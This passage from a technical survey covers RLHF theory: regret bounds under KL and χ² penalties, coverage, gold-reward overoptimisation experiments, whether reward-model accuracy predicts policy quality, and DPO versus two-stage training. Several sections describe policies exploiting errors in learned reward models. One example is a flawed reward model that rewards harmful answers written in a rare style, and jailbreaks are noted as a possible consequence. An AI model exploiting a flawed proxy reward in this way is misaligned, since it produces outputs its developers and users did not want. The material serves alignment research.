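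Pessimism helps because it makes the mean squared error largest when π_mid is π_β. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C and β = 0.1, the reward model overrates C by 0.50. The penalised optimum π_β gives C 0.03% of the time, and the trained policy gives it 4% of the time. The mean squared error is therefore 0.0026 under π_β but 0.013 under the trained policy, so a bound that used only the error under π_β would not be safe. With the pessimistic rewards of 0.45, 0.45 and 0, every error is an underestimate. Moving from r* towards these rewards takes probability away from the responses they underrate most, so the mean squared error falls from 0.017 to 0.012. The paper proves that the error always falls in this way when no reward is too high. The error under π_β then bounds the regret, so the data need to cover only π_β.

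The resulting number of comparisons is of order D²(π_β) · log N/(βt), where D²(π_β) averages the coverage coefficient over the responses that π_β gives. For small t, every method needs at least the order of K · log N/(βt) comparisons on some problem, where K is the largest density ratio of π_β to π_ref. In this sense, single-policy coverage is both sufficient and necessary for the 1/t rate, and here the coverage coefficient multiplies that rate. But the two coefficients don't quite match. In an example with the same features as the accurate and brief summaries, K can be arbitrarily large while D²(π_β) stays below 12.

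The same paper finds that a χ² penalty needs no coverage condition. With χ² in place of KL in the objective, the penalised regret is at most of order ε²/β for both scores and comparisons. The χ² penalty keeps its optimum so close to π_ref that the error on the data is enough to bound the regret. Simulations with scores were consistent with this, since changing the reference policy changed the regret under a KL penalty but made little difference under χ² once the sample was large.

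What happens as the penalty weakens is clearest when responses share no features. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study this case with scores as feedback. Let G be the number of prompts times the number of responses times K. Up to logarithms, the best achievable penalised regret is of order

- G/(βn) if β is above √(G/n)
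- √(G/n) if β is below it.

With 100 prompts, ten responses to each, K = 10 and a million scores, the regret is 0.05 at β = 0.2, ignoring constants. It rises to 0.1 at β = 0.1 and stays there for any weaker penalty.

When the penalty is weak, the hard problems have several equally good responses. An unpenalised policy could always give the same one, but π_β has to spread its probability over all of them. If π_ref gives 30 responses equally often and ten of them are equally good, K is close to 3 for π_β, compared with 30 for a policy that always gives the same good response. A problem can therefore be difficult even when K is small, so the bound also includes the number of responses.

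Some training methods use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalises a policy for dropping responses that π_ref gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved the first 1/t bounds for this penalty, again with scores, in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Their upper bound on the number of scores needed is of order K²/(βt) times the numbers of prompts and responses. The lower bound has no factor of K, so it is unknown how much coverage affects the number needed. As the penalty weakens, the rate returns to 1/t², as it does for the usual KL penalty.

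The factor K² can be enormous, because forward KL does little to stop a policy from favouring a rare response. Suppose one response has reward 1 and a probability of one in a million under π_ref, and all others have reward 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response 2% of the time under the usual KL penalty. Under the forward penalty it does so 90% of the time, so K is 900,000.

For comparisons from an unknown data distribution, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* gives both rates in one bound. The penalised regret of PEPO against a policy π* is, up to logarithms and powers of R, at most the smaller of

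√( C(π*) · H/n ) and K(π*) · H/(βn),

where H is e^R times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, and both coverage coefficients are relative to the true data distribution. The first term needs only the average density ratio, and β does not appear in it. The second needs the largest ratio. It is the smaller of the two once n exceeds H · K(π*)²/(β² · C(π*)).

With one prompt, ten responses and R = 1, H is about 270. If the average and largest ratios are both 4, the fast term becomes smaller than the slow one at about 1,100 comparisons when β = 1 and at about 109,000 when β = 0.1. If the largest ratio is 50 and the average is still 4, the figure for β = 0.1 rises to 17 million. The fast rate is therefore useful when the penalty is strong and the policy has no badly covered responses. It is unclear whether χPO, or DPO with an imitation term, can also achieve this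 rate.

### Converting the guarantee back to true reward

Labellers' judgements do not include a KL penalty, so a developer may care about J and not J_β. For any policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This holds because π_β is at least as good as π on the penalised objective, and because the penalty on π̂ is nonnegative. The first term is the penalised regret, which the fast rates bound. The second is the bias from the penalty, which more comparisons do not reduce at a fixed β.

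In the two-response example with g = 1 and β = 1, the penalised regret after 10,000 comparisons is about 0.00005, but the regret in true reward stays at about 0.27 because π_β itself has that much regret.

The developer can lower β as the data accumulate. The policy that always gives the better response has a KL divergence of log 2 from π_ref, so for closely matched responses the two terms add up to about 1/(2βn) + 0.69β. This sum is smallest at β = 0.85/√n, where it equals 1.18/√n. The bound therefore shrinks at the rate 1/√n again, and for 10,000 comparisons it is 0.012, which is worse than the 0.0034 for plain maximisation.

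The χ² penalty leads to the same result. Its penalised regret, of order ε²/β, does not depend on coverage, but the penalty adds a bias of about (β/2) · C(π) relative to a policy π. Choosing β to minimise the sum of the two gives a bound of order √C(π) · ε, which Huang and colleagues obtained directly for true reward.

The KL penalty has another drawback, which is that the coverage coefficient K depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, K can be as large as e^(1/β). Suppose one response has reward 1 and a probability of one in 1,000 under π_ref, and all others have reward 0. The last column of the table shows K/(βt) for t = 0.01, leaving out log N and constants.

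| β | How often π_β gives the good response | True reward lost to the penalty | K | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.997 | 2.7 | 270 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.87 | 129 | 65,000 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 | 957 | 960,000 |
| 0.05 | almost always | below 0.00001 | 1,000 | 2 million |

With β = 1, the penalised problem needs few comparisons because its solution barely differs from the reference policy. Weakening the penalty enough to make the solution useful requires thousands of times as many. K stops growing at 1,000 here only because the good response is not very rare. If the reference policy gave that response with probability 10⁻¹⁰, K would be about 460 million at β = 0.05, and π_β would still give the response less than 5% of the time.

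The constant can be exponential in 1/β even when no response is rare. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves the 1/n rate from comparisons without pessimism, but according to Ji and colleagues, its bound contains a factor of e^(1/β)/β. This factor is about 220,000 at β = 0.1 and nearly 10 billion at β = 0.05.

For true reward, the number of comparisons must grow at least as 1/t² in the worst case, so no conversion can preserve the fast rate in general. A developer still benefits from the saving if they value closeness to π_ref for its own sake, for example because the reference model has abilities that the labellers never tested. If the penalty is there only to guard against errors in r̂, a small penalised regret mainly shows that training has come close to π_β, which may itself be a poor policy.

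## Accurate reward models that still produce poor policies

The regret bounds so far hold for every problem that meets their assumptions, so an ordinary training run may do much better than they suggest. In the worst case there is little room for improvement. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves that for every learning method, some true reward forces a regret of at least the order of

√C · (approximation error) + R · √(C · log N/n),

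with a probability that stays above a fixed positive number. Here C is the limit on the coverage coefficient, R the largest reward and N the number of candidate rewards. How close real training comes to this worst case is a question for experiments.

### Error-regret mismatch

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has a small error on the data but whose optimal policy has a large regret. They define a safe data distribution using an error tolerance m, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and a regret limit L, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. A distribution is safe if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with a mean absolute error of at most m has a regret below L. A single reward model that fails this condition makes the distribution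 unsafe, even if training is unlikely to produce it.

Suppose there is only one prompt, and a policy gives a response with regret L because r̂ scores it at least as highly as the best response. The errors on these two responses must then add up to at least L. The mean error is smallest when all of this error falls on the rarer response, so a regret of L requires a mean error of at least L times the probability of the rarest response in the data. In the example with responses A, B and C, a mean error just over 1% of the reward range is enough for the largest possible regret. Proposition 3.2 gives a similar threshold, tight to within a factor of √2, for tasks with many steps.

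If the data give every response a nonzero probability, a small enough mean error in the reward model guarantees low regret (Theorem 3.1). For a language model, no achievable error is small enough, because some summaries have a probability below 10^(−200) and the mean error would have to be even smaller.

For a fixed tolerance, a data distribution is unsafe if the responses of some bad policy have a combined probability below a threshold m. A reward model can then give those responses the top score while being right about everything else. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data will contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, so overrating them barely raises the training error. If there are at least 1/m such styles of harmful answer (a hundred when m = 1%), with no responses in common, then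 no data distribution is safe, because at least one style must have a probability of m or less.

These results agree with the regret bounds, since the mean error under a policy is at most the mean error on the data times the largest density ratio between the policy and the data. Safety in this sense is a form of all-policy coverage, so it fails where the bound for plain maximisation becomes too loose to be useful. The definition doesn't cover methods that optimise a worst-case value, because the policies they produce may not be optimal for r̂.

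### Mismatch under a penalty

When training penalises departure from the reference policy π_ref, a small enough reward-model error guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than π_ref. This requires that the data give every response some probability and that π_ref is not already optimal for the penalised true objective (Theorem 4.1). But for any fixed error tolerance, the reward model can meet it and still produce a high-regret policy if the worst policy's responses are rare enough in the data. The same holds for comparisons of responses from π_ref and training with a KL penalty if each prompt has one bad response to which π_ref gives a sufficiently low probability (Theorem 6.1).

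Whether a low mean error prevents a poor policy depends on the type of penalty. Suppose that a bad response has a true reward of 0 and a probability of one in a billion under π_ref, that all other responses have a true reward of 1, and that β = 0.1. A KL-penalised policy gives the bad response half the time if r̂ scores it at about 3.1, which adds only three billionths to the mean error. Under the χ² penalty, the score would have to be about 50 million, which would add 0.05 to the mean error. This added error stays at about 0.05 however rare the response is, so a mean error below 0.05 rules out this failure under χ² but not under KL.

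Limiting the learned reward also helps. If all scores lie within a range of 1, the earlier limit of about 22,000 on the density ratio applies, so the KL-penalised policy would give this response at most 0.002% of the time. But a group of overrated responses with a combined probability of one in 10,000 could still make up 69% of the policy's output.

### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring regret requires the true reward, and human labels are too expensive to estimate it precisely for many policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these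 comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

True reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
- PPO: d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a describes the initial gain and b the later loss. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger d.

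More data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one.

The split into reward error and coverage predicts several of these results. The reward error at the trained policy can grow as the policy moves away from the data. More comparisons reduce this error by lowering ε, but repeated passes over the same comparisons add no information about the reward. Two methods can have different reward errors at the same KL, and PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to produce both the gain and the later loss.

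Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy's error were independent of the true reward and both were normally distributed, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would always raise the true reward, though by less than the proxy predicts. For example, if the error's variance were half that of the true reward, the true reward would rise two-thirds as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to errors on responses outside the proxy's training distribution, which is a failure of coverage.

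The decomposition does not predict the shape of the curves or the threshold at 2,000 comparisons, and it does not explain why a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The experiments also exclude labeller error, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

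### More data and larger reward models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found a simpler pattern for the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, keeping 300 pairs per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

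This peak grew roughly as √(log n). For the smallest proxy, a curve of this form explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for one proportional to √n. A curve in log n explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the pattern continues, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about a tenth as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

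Aouad and colleagues derive this law from a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. In this model, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K). The number of comparisons also limits the gain, because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses and contain no information about the others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

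The coverage argument leads to the same law. For best-of-N, C(π) is of order e^K, so the reward error is at most of order √(e^K/n). This bound is small until K approaches log n, then quickly becomes large. The best K is therefore about log n, which allows a gain of about σ√(2 log n). This growth is consistent with regret falling as 1/√n, because that rate applies to a fixed policy π*, whereas the best policy the data can support moves further from the reference policy as n grows.

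The experiment did not train any policies, and its largest N corresponds to a KL of only 8, so it would have missed any peak at a higher KL.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and named the better one, and the policy trained on new pairs of its own stories throughout. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, increasing the reward model from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630, so reward models larger than the policy were still useful.

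Larger policies sometimes overoptimised sooner. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320. This differs from the 2022 result, but that was based on KL distance rather than training steps.

### Held-out accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually assess a reward model by how often it picks the better response in held-out comparisons. This accuracy is a good predictor of best-of-N results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on prompts with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Accuracy correlated at 0.87 with results when each reward model chose the best of 16 responses. For models that call software tools, *ToolRM* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results. Coverage helps explain these correlations, because the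 density ratio is at most 16 or 32.

PPO has no such limit, and reward-model accuracy was much less useful with it. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The least accurate ones produced worse policies, but those with accuracies between 49.8% and 68.5% all led to similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A mismatch in prompts is a coverage problem. The regret bounds don't directly account for the effect of the base model, although the base model may change how the reward model generalises beyond its data.

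In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether test data from the policy itself better predicts the policy's quality, using a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of training comparisons that were between the policy's own responses. They constructed a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave responses very similar scores.

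| Reward model | Variance of its scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of training, the gain in true reward correlated at −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, −0.51 with its accuracy on other responses, and 0.83 with the variance of its scores. The perfectly accurate reward model lowers both accuracy correlations because it led to slow learning. Razin and colleagues prove that when the scores vary little, the gradient is small and stays small, so true reward rises slowly however accurate the reward model is. In the decomposition, this is optimisation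 error, which most regret bounds set to zero.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses ranks the five trained proxies in the same order as variance does, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. But proxies that were accurate only on other models' responses produced poor policies and tended to cause overoptimisation. This favours testing proxies on the policy's own responses, though high accuracy there is not enough to ensure a good policy.

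In a larger comparison, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. No version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative. One version ignored mistakes in which every rejected response scored below the policy's average, since training would not favour those responses anyway, and this usually improved the correlation. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not improve it consistently, so errors on improbable responses were probably not the main reason it was weak.

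How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on what the test covers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. Verdict accuracy was a weak predictor of policy quality, but a score that also checked the explanations had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset.

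A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Averaged over all eight, the verdict-only judges' policies were ahead by 126 Elo points. In a separate test of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

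This reversal depends on the gold model, which was also a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line, which suggests that the gold model's ratings missed an obvious fault.

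### How tight the bounds are in practice

An exact formula shows what separates typical regret from the worst case. After the correction for shifts at each prompt, the average reward error on the data is zero, and the average error at the trained policy is

k · √(C(π̂) − 1) · ε,

where k is the correlation, under μ, between a response's density ratio and its reward error. The bound assumes that k = 1, the case in which Cauchy–Schwarz is tight. If k = 0, the error at π̂ is zero however poor the coverage. In the A/B/C example, k is 0.71.

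The gold-reward experiments suggest that k can fall substantially. For best-of-N, C(π̂) is about N/2, so increasing N from 1,000 to 60,000 multiplies √C(π̂) by 7.7. If the proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to d, as Gao and colleagues observed, the fitted curve implies that the gap between learned and true reward grew by a factor of at most 1.7, so k fell to less than a quarter of its value at N = 1,000.

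Training in small steps can also keep a policy away from the worst reward errors. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, and prove that errors on responses with a low initial probability hardly affect the policy for a limited time. With features of length 1 and reward errors of up to 1, the policy stays within 1% (in total variation distance) of the one trained on the true reward for one unit of training time if those responses have a combined initial probability below about one in a million. This protection disappears quickly with longer training. For two units, the same guarantee requires a combined probability below about one in 24 billion.

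Some reward-model errors speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a more common one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. A policy trained on the true reward can get stuck for a long time on the common response, and a reward model that wrongly scores that response at −1 avoids this. The error still increases ε, and with it the regret bound.

Measuring k directly would show how loose the bounds are. Aouad and colleagues already have almost all the data needed to do this for best-of-N, because they scored 8,192 responses to each test prompt with both the gold model and the proxies. For a policy trained with PPO, researchers would need gold scores for responses from both μ and π̂, and the probability of each response under both. They would also need to repeat the training on several independent sets of comparisons, because a bound that holds with 95% probability has to allow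 for unlucky datasets, and a single run would probably not use one.

A policy with low average regret may still fail seriously on particular prompts. Fluri and colleagues suggest the mismatch between reward-model error and regret as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. People seek out these prompts deliberately, so average regret may greatly understate how badly the policy does on them.

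## Fitting a reward model first or fitting the policy directly

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, while the two-stage method fits a reward model to them and then trains a policy on that model. If the reward class and the policy class each contain the correct function and labels are unlimited, both methods reach the same penalised optimum. If labels are limited or either class leaves out the correct function, either method can do better than the other.

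### Bounds for the two methods

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods when rewards are weighted sums of d_R features and policies are log-linear. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. They assume that the reward class contains r*, that the policy class contains π_ref, and that the policy features can express every reward in the class. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the regret in true reward is

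- two-stage: √(d_R/n) + bias
- DPO: d_P/(βn) + bias,

where the bias is at most β[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)], as before. The omitted coverage factors depend on the direction in feature space about which the comparisons are least informative, so both bounds need all-policy coverage. A separate reward model makes it easy to add pessimism, and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) notes that the two-stage method then needs only single-policy coverage, while plain DPO still needs the data to cover every policy.

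The two-stage method can remove the bias by lowering β to zero, but DPO cannot, because the first term of its bound grows without limit as β approaches zero. The β that minimizes this bound is of order √(d_P/n), and the resulting bound is of the same order. Both methods then have the same rate in n, and the one with fewer features to estimate has the smaller bound.

At a fixed β, which method has the smaller bound depends on the number of comparisons, n. If we ignore the bias, the two-stage bound is smaller when n is below d_P²/(β²d_R), and DPO's is smaller when n is above it. For example, if d_R = d_P = 100 and β = 0.1, both bounds are 0.10 at 10,000 comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons the two-stage bound is 0.32 and DPO's is 1.0, and with 100,000 they are 0.032 and 0.010.

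This reversal does not show that either policy is better. If both methods use the same features, and the policy class consists of π_ref tilted by a weighted sum of them, DPO solves the same logistic regression as the reward model. Its weights are the reward model's weights divided by β, and its policy is exactly the penalised optimum for r̂, so the two methods have the same regret at every n. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also finds no difference in sample complexity in this case. The two-stage bound is too loose for large n because it does not reflect the fast 1/n rate of penalised regret.

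### When the reward class is too small

The ranking can change for a better reason if no reward in the class equals r*. Suppose the closest one differs from r* by up to a on some response. Theorem 6.1 of Nika and colleagues then adds 2a to the two-stage bound, and more comparisons do not reduce this term. For DPO the added term is the smaller of 2a and a multiple of

β · KL(π_fit ‖ π_β),

where π_β is the penalised optimum for r* and π_fit is the log-linear policy closest to it. Nika and colleagues point out that this term vanishes if β shrinks as 1/√n and the divergence stays bounded.

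The divergence KL(π_fit ‖ π_β) often does not stay bounded as β falls. By the identity behind the fast rates, β times this divergence is exactly the penalised regret of π_fit. As β falls, π_β concentrates on the best responses. If the policy class cannot do the same, the divergence grows as 1/β and the penalised regret does not vanish. This happens when the policy class is built from the reward model's own features and no weighted sum of those features gives r*. Because log(π_β/π_ref) equals r*/β up to a shift for each prompt, no policy in the class then equals π_β. DPO therefore avoids the constant error only when its policy class is richer than the reward class.

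Suppose the reward model has 100 features and a = 0.02, the policy class has 1,000 features and contains π_β for every β, and KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = 1. The two-stage method uses β = 0. DPO uses the β that minimises its bound, and the minimum is 2√(1,000/n).

| Comparisons | Two-stage bound | DPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 million | 0.04 | 0.02 |

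The bounds cross at about 1.8 million comparisons. The exact figure means little because the bounds omit constants, but the reversal here reflects a real difference. The simple reward model takes fewer comparisons to estimate than the larger policy class, but it converges to a slightly wrong answer, whereas the policy class can reach the right one.

### Which class is misspecified

Shi and colleagues remove sampling error by assuming unlimited comparisons. Their constructions use three responses. Two are equally good, and the third is worthless although its features lie halfway between those of the other two. For example, the three could be a reply in English, a reply in French, and a reply that switches language halfway through. The true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and π_ref produces each reply with probability 1/3. A restricted class has only one feature, the share of French in the reply. The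 table gives the expected true reward with β = 0.1.

| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the two-stage method learns a reward model that correctly scores the mixed reply as worthless. A restricted policy can avoid that reply only by committing to one language, so maximizing the learned reward produces a policy that does. DPO instead fits the policy directly to the outcomes of all the comparisons. English and French win equally often against each other, so the best weight on the share of French is zero and the policy stays at π_ref.

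*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) helps to explain this difference. It shows that, in a simplified case where the true reward is known and each prompt has two responses, the two-stage method minimises KL(π ‖ π_β) while DPO minimises KL(π_β ‖ π). The first divergence is large when the policy gives responses that π_β rarely gives, such as the mixed reply. The second is large when the policy stops giving responses that π_β gives, as when it stops replying in English.

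In the third row, the restricted reward model gives all three replies the same score, so no policy optimiser can recover the differences between them. As the fourth row illustrates, the two methods produce the same policy whenever every reward in one class corresponds to a policy in the other and vice versa. If both classes are too small and one is larger than the other, either method can produce the better policy.

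Collecting new comparisons from the current policy, which Shi and colleagues call online DPO, can improve on both methods in the fourth row. Suppose the policy is already slightly more likely to write French than English. It then produces more comparisons of French with the mixed reply than of English with the mixed reply. French usually wins these comparisons, and with β = 0.1 that is enough to push the policy further towards French until it almost always writes it. But Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy class is too small, online DPO can fail to improve on ordinary DPO, even with a sampling rule designed for the purpose.

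Researchers tested the predictions on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when the policy was restricted and the reward model was perfect, but worse when the reward model was restricted and the policy was not. Because online DPO receives new labels during training, the second result does not show which method makes better use of a fixed dataset.

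The theory can help a developer choose between the two methods, but it doesn't provide a simple test. A reward model that is much smaller than the policy, or mostly frozen, is more likely to be the main source of error, which favours DPO. A small policy paired with a strong reward model favours the two-stage method. When the models are the same size, the choice also depends on whether the reward or the policy is harder to learn.

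### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A language model chooses its first token before it knows the rest of the response. To represent π_β, it has to raise the probability of a first token a according to

q(a) = β log E[ exp(r*/β) ],

where the average is over the completions that π_ref would write after a. The reward model scores only the finished response and never has to learn q.

Suppose the reward depends only on the second of two tokens. A reward model can then give the first token a weight of zero, but a policy must still learn which first tokens π_ref tends to follow with a good second token. This can depend on every feature of the first token.

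Shi and colleagues turn this idea into a proof with two-token responses. The first token has d features, of which only k affect the reward, and the weights for the second token are known. They show that the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps is of order

- k log d/n for a reward model limited to k nonzero weights
- d/n for DPO, whatever estimator it uses, once n is at least of order d².

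In cited work, a reward model on frozen features needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. If it needs k = 100 of d = 2,000 weights, k log d is 760, so fitting the policy directly would take about 2.6 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. With k = 10, it would take 26 times as many.

The proved advantage is narrower than these figures suggest, because it holds only for an estimator that developers could rarely compute. Finding the best k features exactly means searching over sets of features, which is impractical for large d. The practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and its proved error bound is of order √(k log d/n). That is larger than d/n, the order of DPO's error, for every n at which the lower bound for DPO applies. With d = 2,000 and k = 100, the lower bound starts to apply at around 4 million comparisons, where the practical estimator's bound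 is 0.014 and DPO's error is of order 0.0005.

The separation in regret is also limited. The two-stage upper bound is of order √(dk log d/n), and the lower bound for DPO is of order d²/n. In this example the two-stage bound is smaller only between about 4 million and 10.5 million comparisons. Outside that range, the bounds don't determine which policy is better.

An experiment with far fewer comparisons supports the general idea. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for overall quality and once with labels for safety. When data were scarce, the reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by the DPO policy. This is evidence about reward accuracy, but the gold-reward experiments showed that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy.

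### The loss used to fit the policy

Methods that fit the policy directly also differ in their loss functions. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive one bound for a broad family of these losses. Let z be the first response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), minus the second's. When the first response wins, DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−βz)), which keeps falling as z grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss, (βz − 1)² in their experiment, which rises again once βz exceeds 1.

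Let q be the amount by which the trained policy's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let c be the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast it rises away from its minimum. For DPO with Bradley–Terry choices, their Theorem 3.6 gives

KL(π_β ‖ π̂) ≤ √(q/c) + √(C · q/c) + ½ · e^R · C · q/c,

where R limits the size of the log-ratio differences. C is a coverage coefficient that limits how much the mean squared error of the log-ratios can grow in moving from the data to π_β. It is at most the largest density ratio, and shared features can make it smaller.

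The proof has three steps. First, the curvature of the loss converts the excess loss into a mean squared error of at most 2q/c on the data. Second, coverage converts this into an error under π_β. Third, accounting for the constants that make each policy's probabilities sum to 1 produces the factor e^R. A small divergence implies a small loss of reward. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 changes the expected reward by at most 0.1.

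The bound seems to require only that the data cover π_β, although DPO can fail under such partial coverage. The bound can still hold because the theorem also assumes that every policy in the class gives every response a log-probability between −R/4 and R/4, so no policy can bring a response's probability arbitrarily close to zero. Some summaries have a probability below 10^(−200), so R must exceed 1,800. The formal guarantee is therefore vacuous for a language model, though the way curvature and coverage enter the bound may still be informative.

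Agarwal and colleagues tested the role of curvature on the Reddit summarisation data with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with those of the starting model. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas with the squared loss it rose at a similar rate and stayed high.

| Loss (with π_ref in the log-ratios) | R at the end of training | Curvature c |
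|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared | 4.7 | 2.0 |

These estimates of R come from the training comparisons, so they are much smaller than the theorem requires. The logistic loss flattens as the log-ratio gap grows, so it does little to limit further growth. Under this loss, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries also fell sharply. Under the squared loss, replacing π_ref with a uniform distribution reduced quality slightly but consistently.

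The squared loss has better curvature, but it assumes that the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward gap, so it is somewhat misspecified when Bradley–Terry holds. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1 under Bradley–Terry, the squared loss has target gaps proportional to 0.46 for each of those pairs and 0.76 for A against C. No set of scores fits all three, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, and 0.46 + 0.46 is 0.92.

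*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that IPO and DPO generally reach similar performance at the same KL divergence. Much of IPO's benefit in the summarisation experiment may therefore come from its squared loss keeping the policy closer to π_ref. A developer who stops DPO training early, when performance peaks, would gain less from switching to IPO.

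### Ratings instead of comparisons

Labellers could score each response instead of choosing between two. A score contains more information than a choice, but labellers may use the scale unevenly. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off for unrelated responses.

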